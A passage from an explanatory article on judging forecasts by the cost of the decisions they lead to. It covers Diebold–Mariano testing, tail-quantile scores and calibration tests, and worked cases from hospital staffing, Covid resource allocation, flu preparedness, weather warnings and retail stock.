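V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ₍h−1₎),

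where γ₀ is the ordinary variance, γⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart and h is the forecast horizon. *Confidence intervals using statistical tests*, a tutorial for the open-source Python package scores, explains how to set h. The user counts the outcomes that arrive after the forecast goes out, up to and including the one that it predicts. For the hospital these are today's need and tomorrow's, so h is 2.

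The table compares two models over 12 days at 4 to 1. Errors are need minus forecast, so a positive error means missing beds.

| Day | Old model's error | New model's error | Old cost minus new cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | −14 | −10 | 4 |
| 4 | −9 | −15 | −6 |
| 5 | −8 | −12 | −4 |
| 6 | −25 | −15 | 10 |
| 7 | 7 | −10 | 18 |
| 8 | 5 | −12 | 8 |
| 9 | −10 | −12 | −2 |
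| 10 | −16 | −14 | 2 |
| 11 | −27 | −13 | 14 |
| 12 | −24 | −12 | 12 |

The new model is cheaper by 7 a day on average. The variance γ₀ is 59.7 and the covariance γ₁ is 20.6, so V is 100.8 and DM is 7 / √(100.8/12), or 2.41. Ignoring the overlap, and so leaving out γ₁, would give a DM of 3.14.

Even 2.41 is too generous for such a short record. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe a standard correction from 1997, which multiplies DM by

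√((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T)

and replaces the bell curve with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. Here the factor is 0.874, which lowers the statistic to 2.11, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.20. The 95 percent interval for the saving runs from −0.3 to 14.3 a day. The new model is probably better, but the hospital can't rule out a tie.

For long horizons and short records, V can be negative, and then the statistic can't be computed. With forecasts six steps ahead, this happened in about 20 percent of Harvey and colleagues' simulated records of 16 outcomes and in over 40 percent of those with eight. Treating a negative V as zero would automatically produce a significant result. Harvey and colleagues got the best results with Coroneo and Iacone's variance estimate, which can't be negative.

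Forecasts issued together need similar care because their errors tend to move together. This applies if the hospital forecasts ten wards every morning. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of best practice, handles the 24 hourly prices of a day with one joint test on daily losses. The hospital can likewise add up its wards' costs for each day and test the daily totals.

### Why the tails need more data

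Suppose the hospital wants enough beds on 95 percent of days, which implies a penalty of 19 for each bed it is short and 1 for each bed left empty. One model always forecasts 125 beds and another always forecasts 133, which is almost exactly the 0.95 quantile of need. On days when the hospital needs 125 beds or fewer, the lower forecast's penalty is smaller by 8. On days when it needs 133 or more, the lower forecast's penalty is larger by 152. The higher forecast is better by about 4 a day on average, but that advantage comes entirely from the 11 percent of days when need exceeds 125.

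About one 20-day record in nine contains no such day. The worse model then scores better by 8 every day, so the variance is zero and DM is infinite in its favour. The hospital would need roughly 760 days of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the true difference.

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that the same holds for any two quantile forecasts. The difference between their scores can be calculated beforehand except on days when the outcome lands beyond at least one of the forecasts, so the number of those days is the effective sample size. In his simulations of prediction intervals that were equally good on average, the Diebold–Mariano test favoured the narrower interval too often. It did so at more than twice the intended rate in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses, and in some heavy-tailed cases with up to 63. The table shows how long a record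 takes to reach 25 expected misses if the forecasts are about right.

| Asymmetry level | Cost ratio | Days above the forecast, per 100 | Days needed for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 20 | 125 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 1 | 2,500 |

The 12-day example has only four days above either forecast, so even its corrected result is a rough guide.

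With short samples, the test can also favour a forecast that understates risk over a correct one. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, compared two such forecasts of the worst 1 percent of daily returns. With 251 days of data, the test significantly favoured the correct forecast in 0.9 percent of simulations and the wrong one in 3.8 percent. When volatility changed over time, as it does in real markets, the figures were 0.5 and 10 percent. With 2,500 days and constant volatility, the test favoured the correct forecast in 15 percent of simulations and the wrong one in 0.3 percent. The equivalent mistake for a hospital is choosing a model that underpredicts demand on its busiest days.

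The standard small-sample correction barely helps, because the differences are lopsided, with many small wins for the lower forecast and a few large losses. Coelho got much better results from a bootstrap. The analyst draws days at random from the record, with replacement, to build several hundred artificial records. For each one, the analyst calculates the statistic using the difference between its average and the original average, then takes the thresholds from these values instead of from the bell curve. If neighbouring days are related, the analyst draws blocks of consecutive days. With an intended rate of 2.5 percent, the bootstrap wrongly favoured the narrower interval in at most 3.6 percent of simulations, except in the smallest case, where it did so in 6.4 percent. But resampling cannot add information to a record with only four informative days.

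Extremely variable outcomes can also make these tests unreliable. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) finds that when the variance of the cost differences is infinite, a test with an intended error rate of 5 percent can wrongly indicate a difference between equally good forecasts as often as 70 percent of the time.

### Testing calibration and discrimination separately

Two models can have similar scores for different reasons, and the hospital can fix a bias much more easily than a lack of information. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) provides tests for whether two models differ in miscalibration or in discrimination. The tests recalibrate each model by fitting a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast, using the same loss as the score.

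Their example uses forecasts of the 1 percent quantile of daily returns on a US share index future from 2008 to 2022. Lower values are better for the score and miscalibration, and higher values are better for discrimination.

| Model | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses prices within the day | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 |
| Uses daily volatility | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 |
| Repeats the quantile of the past 250 days | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

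The last model has by far the worst score, but it is the only one that passes a standard calibration test. A bank that chose by that test alone would pick the model that reacts most slowly to a crisis.

Testing calibration and discrimination separately can also detect differences that the overall score does not show. Dimitriadis and Puke compared inflation forecasts by professionals and consumers and found no significant difference in squared error. The two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals had significantly better discrimination. The tests need enough tail data, however. With 500 observations, the discrimination test gave too many false alarms at the 1 percent quantile.

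### Choices that can manufacture a winner

An analyst who picks the asymmetry level after seeing the results can often decide which forecast wins. A tutorial on forecast scores compares two sets of artificial rainfall forecasts with nearly identical mean squared errors, 5.40 and 5.38. A score for the mean that emphasizes heavy rain strongly favors the first set, at 68 against 115 (lower is better). A score for the 0.9 quantile favors the second set, at 0.12 against 0.77. The second set's forecasts tend to be too high for the mean, which makes them better forecasts of a high quantile. Each score is legitimate for some user, so a reader who sees only one can't tell whether the analyst chose it because it fit the decision or because it gave the preferred result.

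Testing many quantile levels also raises the chance of a false winner. With 19 independent tests at the 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one would be 62 percent. Tests at neighbouring quantile levels share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5 percent. The analyst should name one quantile level for the main test and use the others to check whether the ranking holds. If several matter equally, dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests is a simple, cautious adjustment.

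Comparing many models creates the same risk. Bauer describes the model confidence set, a procedure that drops models one at a time until it can no longer detect a difference among those left. If the hospital ends up with five models that it can't tell apart, it can reasonably choose the cheapest to run.

Scoring a model on the days used to set its margin also makes it look better than it is, as the five-day example with 14 and 19 extra beds showed. Dimitriadis and Puke prove that their recalibration can never worsen the score on the data used to fit it. More flexible adjustments improve that score more, so a model with a separate margin for each weekday will beat the same model with a single margin on those data even if weekdays make no difference. Tuning a model's other settings on the scoring data has the same effect. Coelho chose each forecasting method's best settings on the same data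 he used to score it, so he doesn't treat his results as a ranking of the methods.

Averages over sites of very different size can hide who benefits. Suppose a health authority runs one large hospital and nine small clinics.

| Daily cost | Large hospital | Each clinic | Total | Average share of the benchmark's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple benchmark | 80 | 8 | 152 | 100% |
| Model 1 | 60 | 4 | 96 | 52.5% |
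| Model 2 | 50 | 5 | 95 | 62.5% |

Model 2 has the lower total, although it costs 25 percent more than Model 1 at nine of the ten sites. If one budget pays for everything, the total is the right figure. If the authority wants to know which model suits a typical site, the average share is better, provided the analyst calculates the benchmark's cost from earlier data. The authority could also use Model 2 at the hospital and Model 1 at the clinics, which would cost 86.

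### A reporting routine

Someone who reports a comparison can prevent most of these problems with six steps:

1. State the decision and the cost of each kind of error, and name the quantity that the forecasters had to report.
2. Fix the asymmetry level, the test period and the method of adjustment before looking at any scores.
3. Show a standard score, such as mean absolute error, beside the decision score.
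4. Show the results over the plausible range of cost ratios, adjusting every model to each ratio.
5. Give the gap in money or another unit of cost, with an interval and the number of days above the forecasts.
6. Include a naive benchmark and adjust it in the same way as the models.

The routine and surge models show what such a report might look like. The benchmark is the best constant number of beds, and costs are per day, with an idle bed costing 1.

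| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Cost at 2 to 1 | Cost at 4 to 1 (main test) | Cost at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number every day | 12 | 15 | 21 | 33 |
| Routine model | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Surge model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a penalty ratio of 8 to 1, the routine model saves almost nothing compared with the benchmark of staffing 120 beds every day, although its absolute error is only a third as large.

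If an idle bed costs 300 euros and a missing bed costs four times as much, the surge model saves 1,800 euros a day. If the hospital had measured this over 100 days with ten surges, the 95 percent interval would run from about −1,100 to 4,700 euros a day. A manager can use these figures to decide whether to switch now or run both models for another six months. Reporting that the surge model reduced pinball loss by 1.2 would be equally accurate but much less useful for that decision.

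### Software

The scores package covers most of this routine. It includes the pinball loss, threshold-weighted scores, Murphy diagrams, block bootstrap resampling and two versions of the Diebold–Mariano test, one of which always gives a positive variance estimate. Dimitriadis and Puke provide an R package, SDI, for their calibration and discrimination tests, and Coelho has published the code behind his results. MATLAB code is available for the asymmetric score in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, which also adapts the Diebold–Mariano test to that score.

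Default settings need checking. One Python function for the test, published on PyPI, defaults to squared error and a forecast horizon of 1. A hospital that kept these defaults would test the wrong loss and ignore the overlap between its forecasts.

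## What happened to rankings in epidemic and weather forecasting

Epidemic and weather forecasting are good fields for checking how often a decision-based score changes the ranking of models, because public archives hold years of competing forecasts for the same days and places. Researchers can work out the action each forecast would have led to and compare the resulting ranking with the usual one.

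### Sharing a scarce supply among the states

Gerding and colleagues imagined an official who has 15,000 units of a medical resource to divide among the 50 US states and Washington, DC. Every new Covid-19 hospital patient needs one unit, and the loss from leaving a patient without one is the same in every state.

The official can't order more units when the forecast is uncertain, only move them between states. Suppose her current split gives Ohio a 90 percent chance of having enough and Florida a 70 percent chance. Taking one unit from Ohio leaves a patient there without one with probability 0.1, and sending it to Florida helps a patient there with probability 0.3. The move therefore lowers the expected number of patients without a unit by 0.2. Such moves stop helping once every state has the same forecast probability of having enough, so the best split gives each state the same quantile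 of its own forecast, at whatever level makes the total 15,000. Unlike the hospital's quantile level for staffing beds, which depends on costs, this level depends on the size of the supply.

The allocation score applies the three-step recipe to this decision. It counts the patients who would go without a unit under the split that is best according to the forecast, then subtracts the shortfall that no split could have avoided because total need exceeded supply. The score is the avoidable unmet need, so a perfect score is 0.

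Gerding and colleagues illustrate the score with two places, where the forecast need averages 1 unit in one and 4 units in the other. Both forecasts follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most likely but large ones are possible.

- With 10 units to share, the best split is 2 and 8, which gives each place an 86 percent chance of having enough. If the places turn out to need 1 and 10, the larger one is 2 units short. Someone who knew the need in advance would still have been 1 unit short, so the score is 1.
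- With 5 units, the best split is 1 and 4, and the larger place is 6 units short. No other split would have left fewer patients without a unit, so the score is 0.

The allocation score mainly rewards forecasters for getting the proportions between places right. A forecast with averages of 2 and 8 leads to the same splits and gets the same scores as one with averages of 1 and 4, although it predicts twice as much need. The weighted interval score (WIS) is calculated for each place separately, so it penalizes a forecaster who is too high everywhere, even if the official would have divided the supply perfectly. The allocation score also depends on how scarce the resource is, because the split matters most when the supply is close to the total need. If there is far too little or more than enough, almost any sensible split does about as well as any other.

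### The Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues rescored the Forecast Hub's 14-day-ahead forecasts of daily hospital admissions for the winter of 2021–22, when the Omicron variant spread through the United States. On 3 January 2022, hospitals admitted 19,581 patients, so at least 4,581 would have gone without a unit however the units were divided. The table shows six of the ten models that forecast that day and a benchmark that allocates the units in proportion to population. Each model's rank is in brackets.

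| Forecast for 3 January 2022 | Avoidable unmet need | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 (1) | 133 (4) |
| Split by population | 865 | – |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 (2) | 159 (5) |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 (3) | 91 (1) |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 (8) | 102 (2) |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 (9) | 129 (3) |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 (10) | 213 (10) |

WIS penalized CU-select heavily because its forecasts were too low in most places. But the forecasts were in roughly the right proportion to one another, so they split the units well among the states. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to actual admissions in many states, but its errors varied from state to state. Allocating units by its forecasts would have sent spare units to Pennsylvania and Michigan that patients in Florida and California needed.

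The official might not know her supply exactly, so Gerding and colleagues also averaged the score over supplies from 200 to 60,000 units. CU-select stayed first and UVA-Ensemble stayed last, but USC-SI_kJalpha fell from third among the models to seventh when every supply counted equally. A ranking by allocation score therefore depends on the stated supply, just as a ranking by pinball loss depends on the stated cost ratio.

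One day is a small sample. Nine models submitted forecasts in each of 13 consecutive weeks, and their averages tell a calmer story.

| Forecast, 13-week average | Rank on WIS | Rank on allocation | Avoidable unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1 | 4 | 526 |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 2 | 1 | 389 |
| CU-select | 3 | 3 | 502 |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 4 | 2 | 483 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 5 | 5 | 594 |
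| JHUAPL-Gecko | 6 | 8 | 929 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 7 | 6 | 643 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 8 | 7 | 707 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 9 | 9 | 1,473 |
| Split by population | – | – | 464 |

The same four models rank highest on both WIS and allocation, and the same five rank lowest. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns had the best WIS but came fourth among the models on allocation. USC-SI_kJalpha had the best WIS on 3 January but was last on both measures over the whole period.

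Only COVIDhub-ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many teams, beat the split by population, which uses no forecast. It had 16 percent less avoidable unmet need, while no individual model did better than the split. This comparison isn't possible with WIS, because a split by population isn't a probability distribution. For an official deciding whether to use forecasts at all, it matters more than how the models rank against each other.

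Even the rankings by 13-week average depend mostly on the weeks around the peak of a single wave. On the first three Mondays of December and the last three of February, every model scored below 500 and the average across models was below 100. The teams also didn't know that anyone would grade them on allocation, and a team that had known might have worked harder on the proportions between states.

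The organizations that run these forecasts have kept the standard scores. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, a study of US flu admissions from 2022 to 2025, scores combined forecasts by weighted interval score (WIS), absolute error and how often the intervals contained the outcome. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* divides admissions by population before calculating WIS, so that regions of different sizes are comparable. The scores in both studies penalize a forecast that is ten patients too high as much as one that is ten too low.

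### Preparing for a severe flu season

Seasonal flu is different because health authorities can usually buy more vaccine or run a bigger campaign if they decide early enough. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a yes-or-no decision at the start of the season. Preparing costs C, failing to prepare for a severe season costs L, and the authority follows the usual rule of preparing when the forecast probability of a severe season is above C/L.

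Their Value Score compares three authorities that face the same seasons:

VS = (E_b − E_f) / (E_b − E_p),

where E_f is the average expense of an authority that follows the forecast, E_b that of one that relies on how often past seasons were severe, and E_p that of one with perfect foresight. A score of 1 means that the forecast was as good as perfect foresight, 0 means that it was no better than the historical frequency, and a negative score means that the authority would have done better without it. Unlike most scores in earlier sections, higher is better.

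Gerlee and colleagues use a pair of forecasts to show why this score can disagree with standard ones. Both are normal distributions with the same spread, and one is too high by exactly as much as the other is too low. If the outcome is also normal, the two have the same expected WIS and the same expected log score. But if they lead to different decisions, the difference in expected expense, high forecast minus low forecast, is

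ΔE = L × (C/L − p),

where p is the true probability of the event. The reason is simple. The high forecast leads the authority to prepare and pay C. The low one leads it to do nothing and lose L with probability p.

The hospital's overflow ward works the same way. Opening it costs 10, and the true probability of needing it is 0.16. The correct mean is 100 beds. A forecaster whose mean is 110 gives a probability of 0.31, and one whose mean is 90 gives 0.07.

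| Loss if the ward is shut when needed | C/L | Cost with the high forecast (opens) | Cost with the low forecast (stays shut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 15.9 |

The weighted interval score (WIS) rates the two forecasts as equally good, but the low forecast is better for a hospital that loses 50 and the high forecast is better for a hospital that loses 100.

Gerlee and colleagues ran their test on real forecasts from FluSight, a challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 2013. The models forecast the share of outpatient visits that involve flu-like symptoms. A season counts as severe if that share peaks above 6.6 percent, and the authority decides whether to act in the first week when the share is above its normal level. The table shows each model's average Value Score over cost–loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.95,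 next to its place among these seven models in FluSight's original ranking, which used a version of the log score.

| Model | Average Value Score | Place on the log score |
|---|---|---|
| CU-BMA | 0.47 | 6 |
| ReichLab-KDE | 0.06 | 7 |
| Delphi-Density1 | −0.10 | 2 |
| Delphi-Density2 | −0.10 | 1 |
| LANL-DBM | −0.18 | 3 |
| ReichLab-KCDE | −0.24 | 4 |
| CU-EAKFC-SIRS | −2.60 | 5 |

The two models ranked lowest by log score move to the top and are the only ones with positive averages, while the other five keep almost the same order. One of the top two, ReichLab-KDE, is a benchmark that uses only data from past seasons.

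The evidence for this change at the top of the ranking is very thin. The averages cover seven seasons, and only one, 2017–18, was severe. CU-BMA gave that season a 0.545 probability of being severe. It gave one of the other six 0.385 and the remaining five less than 0.1. Its average Value Score depends heavily on the 2017–18 forecast. Recalculated from the published probabilities, the average would have been about 0.2 if CU-BMA had given that season 0.30 instead of 0.545.

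The benchmark also affects the results. Gerlee and colleagues set the historical probability of a severe season at 0.32, but only one in seven of the scored seasons (0.14) was severe. An authority that relies on the historical probability prepares every year if its cost–loss ratio is below 0.32. At a ratio of 0.25, a forecaster who always ruled out a severe season would have earned a Value Score of 0.5, because preparing every year cost more than never preparing in that period. A positive score at ratios between 0.14 and 0.32 is therefore weak evidence of skill.

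The averages are also hard to interpret because the Value Score has an upper limit but no lower one. At a cost–loss ratio of 0.9, an authority relying on history would never prepare, and perfect foresight would save it only a tenth of L in the one severe season. If a model led it to prepare only once, for a normal season, the authority would waste nine times that amount and the model would score −9. A few cost–loss ratios can therefore dominate an average such as −2.60. Gerlee and colleagues averaged over nearly the whole range because they had no estimate of the real ratio. An authority that can narrow the ratio down should look only at that part of the curve. Five of the six models in FluSight's combined forecast had a positive score at some ratio.

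When Gerlee and colleagues repeated the exercise with forecasts issued one to five weeks later, CU-EAKFC-SIRS became more valuable and LANL-DBM became less valuable, even though LANL-DBM was more accurate closer to the peak. Later forecasts should usually be more valuable, so this drop is another sign of how few seasons the exercise covers.

### A larger test on weekly forecasts

Blomster (2026), *Evaluating the Relationship Between Forecast Accuracy and Economic Value of Forecast*, a master's thesis from the same Swedish university that Gerlee supervised, applied the method to far more decisions. He compared nine FluSight models, including the combined forecast, over nine seasons. The event was a rise in flu-like illness of at least a given percentage over the next one to four weeks. He varied that percentage from 0 to 50 and the cost–loss ratio from 0.05 to 0.95. He estimated the historical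 probability from earlier seasons only, so that the benchmark used no future information.

Blomster ranked the models by absolute error, WIS and log score, then compared each ranking with the ranking by Value Score. The correlations between rankings were often moderate to strong and rarely negative. The combined forecast and the two versions of ReichLab-KCDE did well on both accuracy and value. Blomster found no clear pattern in how agreement varied with cost–loss ratio, event size or horizon.

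Two models ranked differently in the weekly test than in the study of severe seasons. CU-BMA, the most valuable model in severe seasons, was poor on both accuracy and value in the weekly test. CU-EAKFC-SIRS, the least valuable in severe seasons, did somewhat better on value than on accuracy in the weekly test. Predicting in autumn how high a season will peak is a different task from predicting next month's change, so a model could really be good at one and bad at the other. But CU-BMA's success comes from one severe season, while the weekly test covers roughly 30 weeks of forecasts a year, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

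Skill and value differed in one respect. Forecasts became less accurate at longer horizons, but their value over the historical benchmark tended to increase. Blomster suggests that either large changes in illness are more common over four weeks than over one, which gives a forecast more opportunities to change a decision, or the benchmark does worse over longer periods. A user who chose a planning horizon by accuracy alone would choose the shortest one, where there may be little to decide. The value score was sometimes undefined for large rises within a single week, because these were so rare that even a perfect forecast would have saved nothing.

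*From metric to action* (Mills, Irons and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to forecasts of weekly Covid-19 cases. It reports that combined forecasts often gave decision makers the most value, though not for every kind of decision maker, event or place.

### How meteorologists measure value

Gerlee and colleagues borrowed the Value Score from meteorology, where researchers call the same formula relative economic value. Weather forecasters have many more events to count, so they usually write it in terms of how often the user acts correctly. Let s be the frequency of the event, H the share of events for which the user took the precaution, and F the share of uneventful days on which she took it anyway. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* gives the expected expense, with a = C/L and the loss counted as 1, as

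a × (H × s + F × (1 − s)) + s × (1 − H).

The user's total expense is the cost of all the precautions plus the loss from missed events. If each precaution costs a, each missed event costs 1, and the event happens in a fraction s of cases, then a user without a forecast would choose the cheaper of always taking the precaution, at an average cost of a, and never taking it, at an average cost of s. With perfect foresight she would take it only when the event was going to happen, at an average cost of a × s.

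When a = s, always acting and never acting cost the same, so the historical frequency gives the user no reason to prefer either, and a forecast can help her most. The relative economic value is then H − F, which is the peak of the value curve as long as the forecast does better than relying on the historical frequency. In the following example, the event happens on one day in ten, and two users receive the same forecast. The cautious user acts on any sign of trouble, and the sparing user acts only when the event is likely.

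| C/L | Acts when likely (H = 0.80, F = 0.05) | Acts on any sign (H = 0.98, F = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The two rules are almost equally good at the peak, but away from it, using the wrong one wastes nearly all of the forecast's value or is worse than having no forecast. A probability forecast therefore tends to be useful to more people than a single yes-or-no forecast, which allows only one rule.

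*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) measured the size of this effect for unusually high and low values of common weather variables. One day ahead, a single deterministic forecast had positive value for cost–loss ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, while an ensemble had positive value from 0.01 to 0.89. But from the seventh day, the ensemble's value shifted towards lower ratios, and for warm extremes at weather stations the deterministic forecast kept a small value at ratios above about 0.3. At long range, a user for whom protection is expensive relative to the potential loss could therefore rank the deterministic forecast above the ensemble.

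All models have difficulty adding value when precautions are very cheap. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that machine-learning models struggled to add value for rain, wind speed and upper-air pressure patterns when the precaution cost less than a hundredth of the loss. Users facing such low costs do well by always taking the precaution, and only an extremely reliable "all clear" would save them money.

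Published value curves usually overstate how useful the forecasts are. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which predicts heavy rain up to six hours ahead, reports the value at the best probability threshold for each cost–loss ratio. As in the road-icing study, this is an upper limit. Some studies then report only the curve's peak, which applies only to users whose cost–loss ratio equals the frequency of the event.

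For rare events, the peak relative value of a forecast can apply to only a small group of users. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) uses machine-learning weather forecasts to decide when an electricity company should send repair crews ahead of a storm. Relative value peaks at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, close to the frequency of the events, so the peak applies to a company whose loss without crews would be about 45 times the cost of sending them. The peak value falls by a fifth, from 0.377 one day ahead to 0.302 five days ahead, so the company could commit crews several days earlier and keep most of the benefit.

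The same study's dollar estimates are much less precise. Under its central assumptions, sending crews early is worthwhile if it costs less than $1,546 per county per day. That threshold rises to $15,457 with a higher value for each unit of undelivered electricity and a larger effect of early crews on repair times. The relative value doesn't depend on either assumption, and a company can use its own costs to find its position on the curve.

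### Machine-learning and physics-based models on the same decisions

The most direct test of whether weather models keep their ranking on decisions comes from Raeth and Ludwig. They compared ArchesWeatherGen, a generative machine-learning model, with IFS ENS, the physics-based ensemble that the European weather centre ECMWF runs. Each supplied 50 forecasts per day for 2021, up to 15 days ahead, and Raeth and Ludwig used the forecasts to make three kinds of decision in Europe:

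- whether to protect crops against frost, with critical temperatures from −4 to 4°C;
- whether to protect the public against heat, with critical temperatures from 30 to 38°C;
- how much electricity an offshore wind farm should promise to deliver, with three levels of penalty for delivering too little.

For frost and heat, they set the cost of a missed precaution at 10r and that of an unnecessary one at 10(1 − r), so r plays the same role as the asymmetry level τ. They recorded the cost of each model's decisions and the cost gap, which is the difference between that cost and the cost the forecast had implied. When the gap is small, a user can rely on the forecast to budget for the outcome.

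| Decision | Standard scores | Result on the decision (ArchesWeatherGen compared with IFS ENS) |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, 15 days ahead | CRPS nearly the same | Costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops, up to 11% higher for sensitive ones |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | CRPS nearly the same | Costs up to 9% lower at high critical temperatures |
| Wind power, 1 day ahead | IFS ENS slightly better on CRPS | ArchesWeatherGen slightly cheaper |

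The cost gap followed a similar pattern. It ranged from 19 percent smaller to 15 percent larger for frost and was up to 18 percent smaller for heat.

Raeth and Ludwig think a simple bias is unlikely to explain the frost results, although a model that runs cold does well when missed frosts are penalized heavily. Their checks showed no systematic bias at the longest horizons, and differences in the cost gap remained when the two errors were equally bad. The models seem to describe different parts of the temperature range with different accuracy. CRPS averages over the whole range, and adding a margin to the forecasts can't correct a ranking reversal that arises this way.

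Bias may explain the wind result. One day ahead, IFS ENS slightly overestimated wind speeds, so a wind farm that followed it would promise too much power and pay the penalty for falling short. A surplus has no penalty, because the operator can turn the turbines down. Raeth and Ludwig attribute the small overall differences on this decision to its structure. A wind farm's choices depend on the whole range of wind speeds, which CRPS also covers, while a fruit grower's depend on a few degrees around one temperature.

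The 15 and 11 percent figures are the largest differences across a grid of critical temperatures and cost ratios, in a single year. They are for forecasts made 15 days ahead, but a grower who covers plants can often wait until the day before. Raeth and Ludwig also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, whichever was closest to that model's own data. The costs are all plausible but invented.

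Most evaluations of machine-learning weather models don't judge forecasts by the decisions they lead to. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, compared three machine-learning models with the ECMWF ensemble on rainfall over Africa. They first recalibrated every model the same way, which removes ranking reversals caused by bias. The machine-learning models then had a CRPS about 5 percent better at the median location, while the physics-based ensemble was better in dry, high areas. Recalibration also brought GraphCast, which gives only a single forecast, level with an ensemble model over the years that both covered, though the ensemble did better at long range. Some of the test years overlap with data used to fine-tune the machine-learning models, which may favor those models.

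The comparison of information is careful, but a 5 percent advantage in CRPS is smaller than the differences Raeth and Ludwig found between models with nearly equal CRPS. An irrigation manager or a flood agency can't choose a model based on that advantage.

The cost–loss model may be too simple for some of these users. In *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) add penalties for consecutive misses, whose damage compounds, and for repeated false alarms, which make people stop trusting the warnings. For cities with high losses from weather disasters, they report that a forecast's value depended on which penalty they chose. Their conference summary gives no figures for the size of this effect.

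### How far the rankings moved

Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau, puts the epidemic studies on one scale. The first three values below are calculated from the published results.

| Comparison | Models | Rank correlation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation score and WIS, 3 January 2022 | 10 | 0.33 | One day |
| Allocation score and WIS, 13-week average | 9 | 0.83 | One Covid-19 wave |
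| Value Score and log score, severe flu seasons | 7 | about −0.3 | Seven seasons, one of them severe |
| Value Score and accuracy, weekly flu decisions | 9 | Mostly positive | Nine seasons |

With nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 13-week correlation is above that. The negative correlation, which comes from the comparison decided by the fewest events, is far from significant. It also compares scores for different sets of forecasts, because FluSight's log-score ranking covered all of its seasonal targets, including when the season starts and peaks.

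Even when two rankings are highly correlated, choosing the top model from the wrong one can lead to a much worse decision. Over the 13 weeks of the Omicron wave, using the model with the best WIS would have led to 526 avoidable cases of unmet need per forecast date, 35 percent more than the 389 for the model with the best allocation score. Dividing resources by population would also have done better than using the model with the best WIS.

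Rank correlation means little for the weather comparison because, with only two models, the ranking can only hold or flip. The ranking flipped within a few degrees of critical temperature, with cost differences of 10 to 15 percent at the extremes.

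## What happened to rankings in stock control, staffing, energy and finance

Companies that order stock, schedule staff or trade electricity can calculate how much money a forecast would have cost them. Researchers estimate this cost by feeding competing forecasts into a simulated business, then compare the ranking by cost with the ranking by accuracy. In some of these studies the most accurate model also leads to the lowest cost, or nearly the lowest, while in others it ranks close to last on cost.

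### Shop orders that follow the forecast

The simplest simulation treats each day separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026) used sales from one food department in Walmart's Californian stores, taken from the M5 forecasting competition data. Seven models forecast each product's sales one day ahead for 28 days, and the simulated shop ordered exactly the forecast amount. Each leftover unit cost 1, and each missing unit cost 2, 5 or 10.

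| Model | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Cost at 2 to 1 | Cost at 5 to 1 | Cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.207 | 1.243 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN | 2.260 | 1.293 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |
| XGBoost | 2.294 | 1.289 | 1.926 | 3.839 | 7.028 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.296 | 1.293 | 1.933 | 3.854 | 7.054 |
| ARIMA | 2.636 | 1.486 | 2.179 | 4.258 | 7.722 |
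| Holt-Winters | 2.677 | 1.487 | 2.157 | 4.182 | 7.558 |
| Yesterday's sales | 2.909 | 1.505 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 |

The LSTM and the temporal CNN are neural networks for sequences, XGBoost and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, and ARIMA and Holt-Winters are classical statistical methods. The LSTM is the most accurate model and has the lowest penalty when the penalty ratio is 2 to 1, but the temporal CNN has a lower one at the two higher ratios.

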